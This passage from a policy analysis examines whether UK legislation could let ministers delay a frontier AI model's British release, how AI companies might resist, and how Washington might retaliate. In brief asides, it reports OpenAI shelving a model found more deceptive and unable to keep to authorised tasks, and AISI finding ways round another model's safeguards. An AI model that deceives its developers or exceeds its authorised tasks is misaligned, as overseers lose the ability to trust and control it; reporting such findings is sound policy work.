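A broader reading is possible, because a developer that the regulator has designated is itself a regulated company. The minister could therefore direct the developer not to supply the model. Wording that the minister Baroness Lloyd proposed in August for the bill's opening summary might help government lawyers. It describes the directions as ones for circumstances "involving a risk to national security interests", according to UK Parliament's *Running list of all amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), and an unsafe frontier model could involve such a risk.

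The broad reading is weaker, partly because a summary at the front of a bill creates no powers. More importantly, the developer comes under the bill only because it supplies the power company. The minister could easily defend a direction about that supply, but a direction about sales to students would be unrelated to the reason for designating the developer. So even on the broad reading, the minister would probably end up with an order that protects essential services but doesn't stop the public launch.

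Ministers have also acted as though they read the bill narrowly. *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that in August they floated a ban on essential services buying from risky vendors. In September Howse reported that they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. They would have had little need to explore either if they thought the bill already let them keep a model off the market. The second idea came close to a hold, but that same month the government rejected the "kill switch", and nothing in Smith's list of the October powers resembles it. Smith thinks the clause goes too far, so she had good reason to mention any power to stop a launch.

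A vendor ban would control use, as Britain's action against the Chinese company Huawei did. Ministers ordered telecoms operators to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, but Huawei could still sell phones in British shops.

Compulsory testing might cause delay indirectly. If the rules required a designated developer to finish certain tests before supplying a new model to an essential service, the company might find it simpler to postpone the whole British launch. But it could instead release the model to the public first and move its regulated customers across once the tests were finished, since developers commonly let business customers stay on an older model for months after a new one comes out.

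A less obvious route is through data centres. Because the bill regulates them, a minister could in principle direct those in Britain not to run a particular model. This would inconvenience a developer that serves its British customers from British data centres. But the developer could serve them from Ireland or Virginia instead, and most customers would notice at most a slightly slower response.

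The business committee's report is further evidence that the bill leaves the gap open. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published it on 18 November, after peers had agreed to the October clause, and still wrote that the UK "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". Parliament had not yet passed the bill, which partly explains that finding. But the committee listed statutory access to models, compulsory incident reporting and the power to halt deployment as separate gaps, and the clause would fill at most the first two, for some developers.

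Burnham conceded to the Liaison Committee that the Cyber Bill does not deal with the whole problem, which also suggests that the bill is too narrow to support a general hold. A minister who wanted to use it for that purpose would now have to explain to a judge why the Prime Minister had thought it did something narrower. The developer's lawyers would certainly quote the concession, though courts seldom give such remarks much weight when they interpret an Act.

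### A late clause with little scrutiny

Smith objects mainly to the procedure. The government introduced the clause at the last stage when peers could make substantial changes. She wrote on Saturday 24 October that the following Monday was likely to be the only real chance for either House to examine it. If so, Parliament had one week to consider the first British powers over frontier developers, which had been absent from the bill for nearly a year.

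The timetable supports her. The Commons finished its main work on the bill on 16 June, four months before the clause existed, so no committee of MPs has gone through the clause line by line. MPs did consider dependence on foreign technology that day, voting by 255 to 77 against making the government publish a strategy on it, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Narayan had also promised on 12 October to consider his proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out, which left only a week to do so before the clause was tabled.

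The government says ministers will write the detailed rules later, after consulting industry. That is a reasonable answer to companies, which care most about the details, but a poor one to Parliament, which can amend the clause but not the rules. A minister who wanted to stretch the powers towards a hold would do so in those rules.

Members of both Houses were uneasy about ministers' powers in the bill before anyone proposed the AI clause. In February the minister confirmed to the Conservative frontbencher Ben Spencer that some part of Parliament would be able to scrutinise national security directions, even in redacted form. When Spencer returned to the subject two weeks later, after the government had sent a letter about it, the government's position was that it would lay copies before Parliament by default, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and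 Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026). "By default" leaves room for secret directions. Secrecy makes sense when a minister has told a water company to close a security hole, but a delayed product launch could hardly be kept secret, since customers would ask about the delay.

The Lords committee that checks whether bills give ministers too much power objected to a clause that would let ministers use regulations to change what their own reports on the regime must cover. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones tabled an amendment to remove it, which appears in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Peers who object to such a minor power would presumably fight much harder over a regulation that let a minister keep an American product off the British market.

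Smith also objects to the substance, arguing that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and needs them quickly, because the same models that help attackers also help defenders find weaknesses first. She cites researchers who had used OpenAI's tools that week to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. The government's own evidence supports this argument. Narayan told Parliament that two trials of frontier AI had found and dealt with 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments. Unless ministers exempted defensive work, a hold would keep a new model from those departments too, while attackers abroad could use it.

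She also cites the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. Britain had no frontier AI law when the researchers counted these cases, so the UK figure is evidence that developers already treat Britain as a separate market. It does not measure how much delay the new clause would add.

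### What remains before the bill becomes law

In early December 2026 the bill is still before Parliament. It began in the previous session, and ministers carried it over into the present one in May, as Osborne Clarke noted. Peers agreed to the AI clause at report stage. The only Lords stage after that is third reading, where peers mostly tidy up the drafting. The bill then goes back to the Commons, where MPs consider the Lords' changes.

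Smith was therefore not quite right that Monday 26 October was the only chance for both Houses. MPs will get a vote on the clause, though ministers usually allow a few hours at most for all the Lords' changes together. Commons rules also let MPs amend a Lords amendment if the change is relevant to it, so an MP could then try to add a power to delay a release, but the attempt would fail without the government's support. The Labour MP Alex Sobel had already proposed "last-resort" powers over AI emergencies in *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026).

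If the two Houses agree, the bill could receive royal assent early in 2027. Ministers would then have to consult on the AI rules, draft them and put them to Parliament. Developers are unlikely to have new duties before late 2027. By then, the leading companies will probably have replaced their current models more than once.

### Why ministers chose a cyber bill

Ministers had a practical reason to use the Cyber Bill. It already had a place in the parliamentary timetable, whereas an AI bill would have needed one in the next King's Speech, displacing another department's bill.

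The Cyber Bill's narrow subject also kept out the copyright dispute that had stalled Kyle's AI bill, because a clause on musicians' royalties would be outside the scope of a bill about the security of power stations.

The clause also suits pro-innovation policy much better than a hold would. It starts with hospitals and utilities, which regulators already supervise, and reaches AI developers through the risk they pose to those services. Ministers can present it as protecting the water supply, which few MPs want to vote against. An AI bill would have invited a debate about whether Britain was open to AI companies.

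Ministers also had a defensive motive. Peers had been complaining about the missing AI provisions since July, and the government has no majority in the Lords. The government could hope to satisfy enough peers with its own clause to avoid losing a vote on something stronger. Leaving the difficult decisions to later rules helps with this, because supporters of regulation can expect those rules to be strict and companies can expect them to be mild.

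People who want a hold power could copy this method. The power would have a better chance if it were attached to a security bill, limited to named dangers and justified by the protection of hospitals, than if it were a chapter in a general AI bill. But the method worked for ministers because they asked for so little. The features that made the clause easy to add, such as its link with essential services and its lack of any provision for stopping a launch, also make it unsuitable as a general hold.

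Reynolds's rejection of a compulsory testing law makes it less likely that ministers will use the clause ambitiously. He spoke seven weeks after his government tabled the clause, which, on Smith's account, lets it test models and make developers test them. The two positions are consistent only if the tests apply to models as suppliers to essential services, and not to every frontier release. Whoever drafts the detailed rules will have to keep to that distinction or persuade the Business Secretary to change his mind.

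## What can AI companies do to deter or shape a hold?

An AI company that opposed a hold power could pause its British investments, launch its models late in Britain, stop letting AISI test them, or lobby ministers for weaker rules. In public, ministers worry most about late launches, as Reynolds did on 6 December. They have more reason to worry about AISI's access, which a company can end immediately without losing sales. But the companies want different things from governments, and two of them delayed their own models this autumn, which makes it harder for the industry to argue that a delay of a few weeks is intolerable.

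### Pausing investment

OpenAI's Stargate UK is the best-known case of an AI company halting a British project. OpenAI announced it with the chip maker Nvidia and the British data-centre company Nscale in September 2025, to coincide with Donald Trump's visit. The computers would go to several sites, including Cobalt Park in the North East growth zone. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* said only that the company would "explore offtake" of, or consider renting, up to 8,000 AI chips in early 2026 and possibly 31,000 later. OpenAI never disclosed the development's planned size, according to Data Centre Review's *OpenAI puts Stargate UK on pause, cites ‘high energy costs’* (2026), whereas Microsoft had put a figure of $30 billion on its British plans for 2025 to 2028.

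OpenAI paused Stargate UK in April 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) reports that the company blamed the price of industrial electricity and Britain's copyright rules for AI, and gave no date for resuming. The project appears not to have resumed. The pause halted little work, since Computer Weekly found no construction under way at Cobalt Park and no planning applications for data centres there. In July, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* that OpenAI had apparently announced the project without visiting a key site.

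In its statement on the pause (Quartz, 2026), OpenAI named regulation and energy costs as the conditions that had to improve, so it had publicly told ministers that its investment depended partly on their rules. But OpenAI also failed to conclude a deal for a similar site in Norway, and Microsoft took the capacity instead, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). Norwegian electricity is cheap and British copyright law does not apply there, so OpenAI's own finances were probably a major factor in both decisions. Patrizio's *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays* (2026) reports that Microsoft left a British data-centre project in October because of delays in getting electricity.

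A hold would not affect a data centre's business, because computers in the North East could go on serving customers in Germany during a four-week British hold. A company that cancelled a data centre over a hold would be making a political point at its own expense. It would be unlikely to say so, because it could plausibly blame electricity prices. This ambiguity would itself be a problem for ministers who had ordered a hold, since they could not tell whether the next cancelled project was a reprisal and the opposition would say that it was.

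Jobs are harder to move. OpenAI and Anthropic, like Google DeepMind, have offices in London largely because many AI researchers already live there. A hold on sales would not stop those researchers from working. OpenAI seems to treat investment in staff separately from investment in infrastructure. When it paused Stargate UK, it said it was still investing in British talent and expanding its presence. A company that objected to a hold would be more likely to put its next team in Paris or Zurich than to close a London office.

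### What the memoranda promise

The government has signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic (February 2025), OpenAI (July 2025) and Google DeepMind (December 2025). None of the memoranda is legally binding.

Anthropic agreed to explore how its Claude models could improve public services and to work with AISI on security research. OpenAI said its memorandum was meant to explore Britain's infrastructure priorities and speed up AI adoption, and it agreed to share technical information about risks. Google DeepMind made more concrete promises to open an automated materials laboratory in Britain in 2026 and give British scientists priority access to some of its research tools. In return, the government mostly offers officials' time, introductions and help finding uses for AI in public services.

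The memoranda do not commit companies to submit every model for testing or ministers to refrain from legislating, so neither side would be in breach if Parliament passed a hold power. A company could let its memorandum lapse in protest, but ministers would lose little measurable benefit, except perhaps in Google DeepMind's case. The memoranda probably matter more for the habits they create. Officials who spend two years planning public services around a company's models will be among the first to warn a minister against delaying the next one.

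### Launching late in Britain

Reynolds's fear that Britain might lose access to the newest models has some precedent. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024, and a month later Fortune (2025) listed it among several AI products that had reached the EU and Britain late or had not yet arrived.

The best evidence on how common this is comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, the study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) that Smith cited against the Cyber Bill clause. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It records which ones reached the EU and the UK later than the United States, or never, and uses public sources to judge the most likely reason.

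Companies delayed or withheld about 26 models in the UK (7 per cent of releases) and about 41 in the EU (11 per cent). GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases in the dataset mainly to regulation. Nine others had a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The regulation responsible was usually data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data, and it affected image, audio and video products more than text. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any releases, though the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months and were not yet enforceable.

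The companies behaved differently under the same rules. Meta delayed or withheld about 15 per cent of its releases in the UK and 26 per cent in the EU, the highest rates of the four. IT Pro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* reports that Meta kept one version of its Llama model out of the EU while planning to release it in Britain, which has similar data protection law. GovAI attributes the gap between the two markets to EU regulators enforcing the law more aggressively and taking longer to clarify how it applied to language models. If that is right, companies accept a strict rule more readily than an unclear one. A British hold with a fixed maximum length and a published test would then cause fewer late launches than a vague power to delay anything unsafe.

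Two of GovAI's findings count against Reynolds. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in Britain. By then, the more serious interruptions came from American export controls and from programmes that limited the most powerful models to selected organisations.

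The study cannot settle what companies would do about a hold, because Britain had no power to impose one during the eight years it covers. Its evidence on motives is inferred from public sources, and companies have an incentive to blame a regulator when a product is not ready. The percentages also give a minor update the same weight as a flagship model. A three-week delay to finish legal paperwork and a delay meant to punish a regulator would probably both be counted as regulatory delays.

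*From Turing to Tomorrow*, also from GovAI, takes the danger more seriously. It argues that if Britain imposes requirements that companies do not already meet elsewhere, some may leave the UK market instead of complying, because it is smaller than the EU's. That is plausible for a permanent and expensive duty, but less so for an occasional delay of four weeks. The hold already keeps the model out during that time, so a company that wanted to punish Britain would have to stay away for longer than the order required and lose sales to any rival still selling there.

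### Withholding models from AISI

AISI's voluntary access to new models nearly broke down in September 2026. Semafor reported that early that month Anthropic declined to submit Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic said was available only to a set of American organisations. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that AISI did not get those models either, making this Anthropic's second refusal in a month.

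The White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access to partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible.

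Narayan told Parliament on 12 October that the talks to reverse this had run from a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland to the UN General Assembly in New York. He said AISI was now evaluating the latest generation of models, and named Google's Gemini 4 Argon. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) recounts an 11 October Telegraph report that the Trump administration had restored AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Narayan's lobbying. Politico had not listed Google among the companies the White House asked, and Narayan named no other company's model, so his statement is only weak evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI had resumed giving AISI access. Chris Elmore's answer of 3 December is a little stronger, because Elmore named Anthropic among the developers with which AISI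 has strong relationships.

So Britain regained its access through persuasion, mostly of Washington. In a dispute over a hold, a company could repeat the September refusal on its own initiative without losing any customers. AISI could still test the model after launch like any other user, but by then it would be too late for a hold, and the developer would not be helping AISI examine what the model can do without its safeguards.

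A hold power would also give companies a new reason to refuse testing. If AISI's test could lead a minister to delay the launch, a company would do better to send the model late, or not at all. Ministers could solve this by making testing compulsory or by barring untested models from launch, so that refusing a test would itself delay the launch. Both options would require the kind of testing law that Reynolds has rejected, and could leave an American company with conflicting instructions from two governments.

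Refusing access is also risky for the companies. Voluntary access is their best argument against legislation, and in February 2024 ministers said that losing confidence in voluntary measures would be a reason to legislate. Another public refusal would help the MPs who want a law, especially if the company could not blame the White House for it.

### Lobbying

Companies have hired people whom ministers know well. Matt Clifford, who wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, took a position at Anthropic that Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called a "global lobbying role". He meant to remain chair of ARIA, the public agency that funds high-risk research. Onwurah's September letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), described this as a clear conflict of interest and asked what checks the government had made.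 Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025, and the former chancellor George Osborne joined OpenAI that December. Lord Booth-Smith, once Sunak's chief of staff, runs Anthropic's policy work in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. He also sits in the Lords, whose rules forbid members from arguing for a paying client in Parliament.

This means a company can get its objections to the right minister quickly and in terms that officials recognise, though it is not evidence that any of these companies has lobbied against a hold.

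The companies also talk directly to the Prime Minister, and Burnham's four principles came partly out of conversations with the leading laboratories, including Anthropic, according to the transcript that Byrne published. The principles include no power to stop a launch, which is what one would expect if companies had more influence over the content of a policy than over whether ministers have one. But the omission may have nothing to do with the companies, since Burnham was looking for principles that other governments could accept.

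AI companies' next opportunity is the consultation on the Cyber Bill's detailed rules. Ministers will need to know how long a test takes, what access testers need and which results should worry them, and most of the people who can answer work for the companies or for AISI. If a hold power ever reached the same stage, companies would probably ask for a short maximum period, a right of appeal and credit for tests already done in the United States. A government that wanted a workable law might agree to all three on their merits.

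### What would a 30-day hold cost?

This illustration uses assumed figures. The developer is the one from the discussion of fines under the Cyber Bill, with an annual turnover of £20 billion, and 5 per cent of its sales are in the UK, somewhat more than Britain's share of the world economy. Its UK revenue is therefore £1 billion a year, or about £82 million in 30 days.

Customers would go on paying for the company's existing models, so it would lose only part of the £82 million. If the new model would have raised revenue by a fifth, the hold would cost the company about £16 million, or less than a thousandth of its turnover.

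If the new model is worth three times the extra money customers would have spent on it, a hold deprives them of about £49 million of benefits. They keep the £16 million they would have spent, so their net loss is £33 million.

The company has more money at stake in the precedent than in the British hold itself. If countries that account for half of its sales copied Britain and held each of its next ten major releases for 30 days, the company would lose £164 million per release, or £1.64 billion in total. If the British hold made that outcome 10 percentage points more likely, the expected cost of the precedent would be £164 million.

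| Effect of one 30-day UK hold | Who bears it | Illustrative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lost UK revenue | The company | £16 million |
| Benefits that customers go without, less the money they save | UK customers | £33 million |
| Greater chance of similar holds abroad | The company | £164 million |

On these figures, the company opposes the hold mainly because other governments might copy it. That risk outweighs the lost revenue as long as the British hold raises the chance of imitation by more than one percentage point. The company would probably talk about its customers, though, because a hospital waiting for a better diagnostic tool is more sympathetic than a developer worried about regulation in Brussels.

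This could change if either of two assumptions is wrong. If the hold applied to one company while its rivals launched freely, some customers might leave for good. Losing a tenth of its British business for a year would cost the company £100 million, slightly less than the table's figure for the precedent. Developers would therefore care a great deal whether a hold covered every model above a certain capability or only their own. The precedent could also be worth less than the figure in the table. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had powers under the AI Act to make a developer restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, so Britain would not be the first to claim such authority, though it might be the first to use it before a launch.

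### The companies disagree about the law

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to give evidence on 13 October. It published questions beforehand in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), including whether testing before release should be "legally mandatory". According to the committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) and its later announcement of the inquiry, all four companies sent senior policy staff, who appeared after a panel that included former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. The committee's report five weeks later showed that the MPs still wanted a law after hearing from the companies.

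Anthropic has moved furthest towards regulation. In 2024, when California was considering an AI safety bill, it asked legislators to cut back the state's power to act before any harm had occurred, and a hold would depend on that kind of power. It now wants legislation. White (2026), *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter from the company's head of UK and Ireland to Liam Byrne, cited five principles for AI safety laws that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just published. They include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. This would restrict work inside the laboratory, so a company could break the limit without releasing anything. Anthropic can therefore support legislation without supporting a British release hold, although it would find it awkward to oppose one on principle.

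The same letter also shows a limit to Anthropic's openness. METR, an independent evaluator, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and found that the company was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks. Anthropic removed parts of the report before publication. White refused to give MPs the full text because it could help competitors, and accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify. Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and said White's reasoning added to concerns that companies were putting competition before public safety. A minister deciding on a hold would want this kind of evidence, but Anthropic withheld it from a committee of MPs despite speaking more favourably about regulation than any other AI company.

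OpenAI's position on regulation has changed with US politics. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that he favoured an agency that could license the most powerful models and revoke their licences. Two years later, under a different president, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Altman was discussing American law both times, but a British hold resembles what he rejected in 2025.

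Meta would probably be the most hostile to a hold. In 2025 it refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed. Judging by GovAI's figures, it also seems the most willing of the four to keep a product out of a market. Google has more staff and property in Britain than the others, and its model was the one Narayan could name when he announced that testing was continuing. It has the most to lose from a dispute with the British government, and perhaps the best chance of settling one in private.

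These differences help ministers, because a company that threatened to leave Britain could not count on its rivals to follow. But ministers could also be tempted to base the law on what the most cooperative company already does. Such a hold would be easy to agree on but might never delay a release.

### Do voluntary delays weaken the case for a hold?

Two companies voluntarily held back models this autumn. On 28 September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

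Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei announced in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This pause is a conditional release hold, but Anthropic set the condition and will decide when it is met.

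These decisions weaken the argument that a hold of a few weeks would do a developer serious commercial harm. Both companies accepted worldwide delays. On the assumptions used above, a 30-day worldwide delay would cost the £20 billion company about £330 million, twenty times as much as a delay in Britain alone. A company that can absorb the larger loss by choice cannot plausibly object to the smaller one on grounds of revenue. It would object instead to losing control of the decision and to setting a precedent for other governments. That objection has some substance, since a company knows more about its model than a minister does and can plan its customers' contracts around a delay it chose.

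The delays are much weaker evidence that Britain does not need a hold. OpenAI's tests apparently caught a bad model in time, but OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the result. Nobody outside a company can count the models it should have held back but released. The peer's account of Fable 5, which Anthropic launched after AISI had found ways round its safeguards, may describe one such model. A hold power is meant for cases where the company and the testers disagree, and a company that delays its own model already agrees with them.

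A voluntary pause also leaves competitors free to carry on. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's delay to training would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. To solve this, Amodei asks for laws that bind everyone.

The pauses are still convenient for ministers who would prefer not to legislate. When David Reed asked the Foreign Office whether it had discussed Anthropic's pause with the Americans, Elmore did not comment on the pause. He pointed to AISI's testing and said that it would publish details of new international technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. As long as companies are seen to stop themselves, ministers can say that the voluntary system works. That argument will last until a company releases a model that its own testers, or Britain's, wanted to withhold.

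## How would the United States respond?

If the American government objected to a British hold, it could raise tariffs on British goods, suspend cooperation on technology or make it harder for AISI to see new models. It has threatened tariffs over British technology rules several times since 2020 and has never collected them. But in December 2025 it suspended a technology agreement with Britain, partly over such rules. Fear of its reaction had already helped to delay Starmer's AI bill.

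### What Britain has at stake

The Technology Prosperity Deal is a memorandum on AI, nuclear energy, fusion and quantum technologies that the British and American governments signed on 18 September 2025, during Donald Trump's state visit. On AI, they said they intended to run joint research programmes, promote exports of American and British chips, data centres and models, and advance "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks". They also wanted AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to collaborate on testing methods and exchange staff. The deal creates no legal obligations and commits no money, according to the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*. Either government can end it, but must give 180 days' notice if the two cannot agree on a date.

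A hold would not breach the deal, because the governments agreed to cooperate within their national laws. American officials could still complain that Britain had promised to help sell American models and was now delaying one.

The memorandum takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a separate tariff agreement, so American negotiators can hold back technology cooperation over an unrelated dispute, and they did so within three months. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-UK Trade Relations* (2026) cites press reports that the American government halted the deal in December 2025 out of frustration with the wider trade talks, particularly over British food rules. The two sides resumed work on nuclear energy in February 2026. In *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, Kirkwood (2026) described the revival in late October as still partial, with talks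 on Britain's digital tax and online safety rules stalled.

Losing the deal would harm Britain less than the publicity of 2025 implied. American companies announced £31 billion of investment alongside it, but the companies decide whether to spend that money, and OpenAI paused its project without prompting from Washington. The governments control only the research programmes and the link between the two testing institutes. The two governments have also kept making narrower agreements during the trade dispute. In September 2026 they prepared to combine expertise in AI, computing and fusion (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, *UK and US fusion strike partnership to accelerate clean energy*, 2026) and set up a defence partnership on AI and autonomous systems (Business Quarter, *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure*, 2026).

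The tariff agreement is worth more. Trump and Starmer announced the general terms of this Economic Prosperity Deal in May 2025. It is not legally binding either. The United States bought $64.8 billion of British goods in 2025 and is the largest single-country market for them, taking 16 per cent of Britain's goods exports. The main terms now in force are:

- most British goods pay an extra 10 per cent tariff;
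- the first 100,000 British cars each year pay 10 per cent, and any more pay 25 per cent;
- British steel and aluminium pay 25 per cent, while other countries' pay 50 per cent;
- some aerospace products pay nothing;
- the United States will not put new tariffs on British medicines through trade investigations before 20 January 2029, and in return Britain pays more for new drugs.

In *Trade Agreements*, a ministerial answer to the Lords, Stockwood (2026) called Britain the only country to have avoided the 50 per cent metals tariff. Washington could withdraw that advantage, or the car quota, without breaking any treaty. If British cars entered America at an average value of $40,000, losing the quota would add $6,000 to the tariff on each, or $600 million a year on 100,000 cars. British manufacturers and American buyers would share the cost.

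The agreement is also unfinished. Lentini and Adam, in *UK-US Economic Prosperity Deal*, a review for the trade group BritishAmerican Business, describe it as a platform for further negotiation and not a full trade agreement. Because the talks cover digital trade, American negotiators could use them to complain about a hold without opening a new dispute.

### How Washington can apply pressure

The main legal tool is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. It lets the US Trade Representative (USTR) investigate a foreign practice that burdens American commerce and, if the practice is unreasonable or discriminatory, respond with tariffs. The tariffs can apply to unrelated goods, so a dispute over an AI model could reduce orders at a British car factory or textile mill.

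In February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs against countries whose taxes or regulations discriminate against American companies. In April 2026 the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, indicated that his office had already drafted some Section 301 actions on digital trade barriers (Hubacker 2026, *Digital services taxes target of draft Section 301 actions, USTR says*).

The president can no longer use his quickest tool, the emergency powers law under which he imposed tariffs almost overnight in 2025. The Supreme Court held in February 2026 that this law does not authorise tariffs. He replaced them with a temporary 10 per cent tariff that expired on 24 July. The day before, he announced Section 301 tariffs on countries that the US Trade Representative accused of failing to keep out goods made with forced labour. The Congressional Research Service found that Britain's rate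 was again 10 per cent. Washington seems to have chosen the rate before the reason. If so, avoiding a dispute over AI would not free Britain from the 10 per cent tariff, though a new dispute might give Washington a reason to charge more.

| Date | American action or threat | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 25% tariffs on about $887 million of British goods over the digital services tax | Suspended the same day and dropped that November |
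| December 2025 | Suspension of the Technology Prosperity Deal | Partly reversed from February 2026 |
| January 2026 | 10% tariffs on Britain and seven other European countries over Greenland | Withdrawn within days |
| April 2026 | A "big tariff" on Britain over the digital services tax | Not imposed by late October |
| June 2026 | 100% tariffs on European countries that bring in digital services taxes | Not imposed on Britain by late October |
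| July 2026 | 10% tariff over forced labour | Imposed, at the rate Britain already paid |

The only new penalty Washington carried out was suspending the technology deal, which cost American consumers nothing, whereas higher tariffs would have raised their prices. This is limited evidence, and Trump often changes his mind, but it suggests that the United States would respond to a hold first by suspending technology cooperation rather than by raising car tariffs.

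### Four earlier disputes

Britain has kept its digital services tax for six years, although Washington has been asking it to drop the tax since 2020. The tax takes 2 per cent of what large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users, and most of the companies that pay it are American. After an investigation of about seven months, USTR found the tax discriminatory (*Notice of Determination Pursuant to Section 301*, 2021). It then announced tariffs but suspended them to allow time for international tax talks. When the two countries reached their 2025 tariff deal, the United States was "disappointed" that Britain had kept the tax (USTR, *U.S.-UK Reach Historic Trade Deal*). Trump threatened a "big tariff" in April 2026 (TIME, 2026), and the Treasury replied that the tax was fair and proportionate (Bloomberg Tax, *UK Defends Digital Services Tax as Fair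 Amid Trump Tariff Threat*, 2026). In August, Greer said the threats were "not a bluff" (The Spectator, *Will Britain back down on the digital services tax?*, 2026). Burnham's government then agreed to discuss the tax, which Ventura's *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (2026) treated as a concession. But Kirkwood cites a Politico report that ministers would replace the tax only once a global solution was in place.

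Like the tax, a hold would fall almost entirely on American companies, even if the law never mentioned nationality. It would cost them far less. The research charity TaxWatch puts the tax's yield at about £800 million a year, fifty times the £16 million that a 30-day hold would cost the developer in the earlier illustration. But a hold would delay the release of American products, while the tax leaves them all on sale. The Treasury also has a financial reason to defend the tax, whereas no British department would earn anything from a hold.

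The dispute with Apple was closer to a hold in form, because a minister gave a secret order to a single American company about its product. In January 2025 the Home Office told Apple to provide access to cloud backups encrypted so that Apple itself could not read them. After the Washington Post revealed the order in February, Apple withdrew the encryption feature from Britain. Trump compared the demand to something China would do, and Tulsi Gabbard, then his director of national intelligence, objected that it threatened Americans' privacy. In August she announced that Britain had agreed to drop it, but by October the Financial Times was reporting that the Home Office had issued a new order, confined to British users' data. A hold would affect only British customers from the start, so Gabbard's main objection would not apply. But Apple's reaction supports Reynolds's worry about losing products,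 since the company withdrew a feature from Britain rather than change it.

American officials object to the Online Safety Act 2023 mainly as a threat to free speech. The Act requires social media and search companies to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content, and Ofcom can fine them up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover. In a February 2025 memorandum, Trump told USTR to examine British and European rules that make American companies restrict speech. State Department officials raised the Act with Ofcom that spring, and in December the department barred two British campaigners against online hate and disinformation from the United States. American negotiators have also used the trade talks to press for changes to the Act. Britain continued to enforce it, including in the dispute over Grok. The Act is comparable to a hold in that it imposes safety rules on American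 products for the benefit of British users. But the American complaint about speech would apply poorly to a hold imposed because AISI had found that outsiders could take over a model's agents, and much better to one imposed because of the model's output about politics.

American pressure helped lead Britain to ban the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G networks. In January 2020 Boris Johnson's government decided to let Huawei supply up to 35 per cent of the less sensitive parts of those networks. American officials wanted it excluded completely and warned that they might share less intelligence with Britain. Dozens of Conservative MPs also rebelled. In May the United States cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology, and British security officials concluded that they could no longer be confident in its equipment. In July ministers banned new purchases from the end of the year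 and ordered the removal of existing 5G equipment by 2027, accepting a delay to 5G of two to three years and a cost of up to £2 billion. This was a much larger sacrifice than a four-week hold on an AI model would be, and it shows that British ministers will restrict an important technology on security grounds. But they did so with America's encouragement and against a Chinese company. Washington would probably welcome a hold on a Chinese model for the same reason, but ministers can infer little from the Huawei case about how it would respond to a hold on an American one.

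In the three disputes over American companies, Britain kept its policy in some form and paid no tariff for it. That record is more reassuring than it should be, because it includes only policies that ministers went through with. A government that expects American retaliation may drop a policy before there is anything to retaliate against. Starmer's delayed AI bill is probably an example.

### What the Trump administration wants

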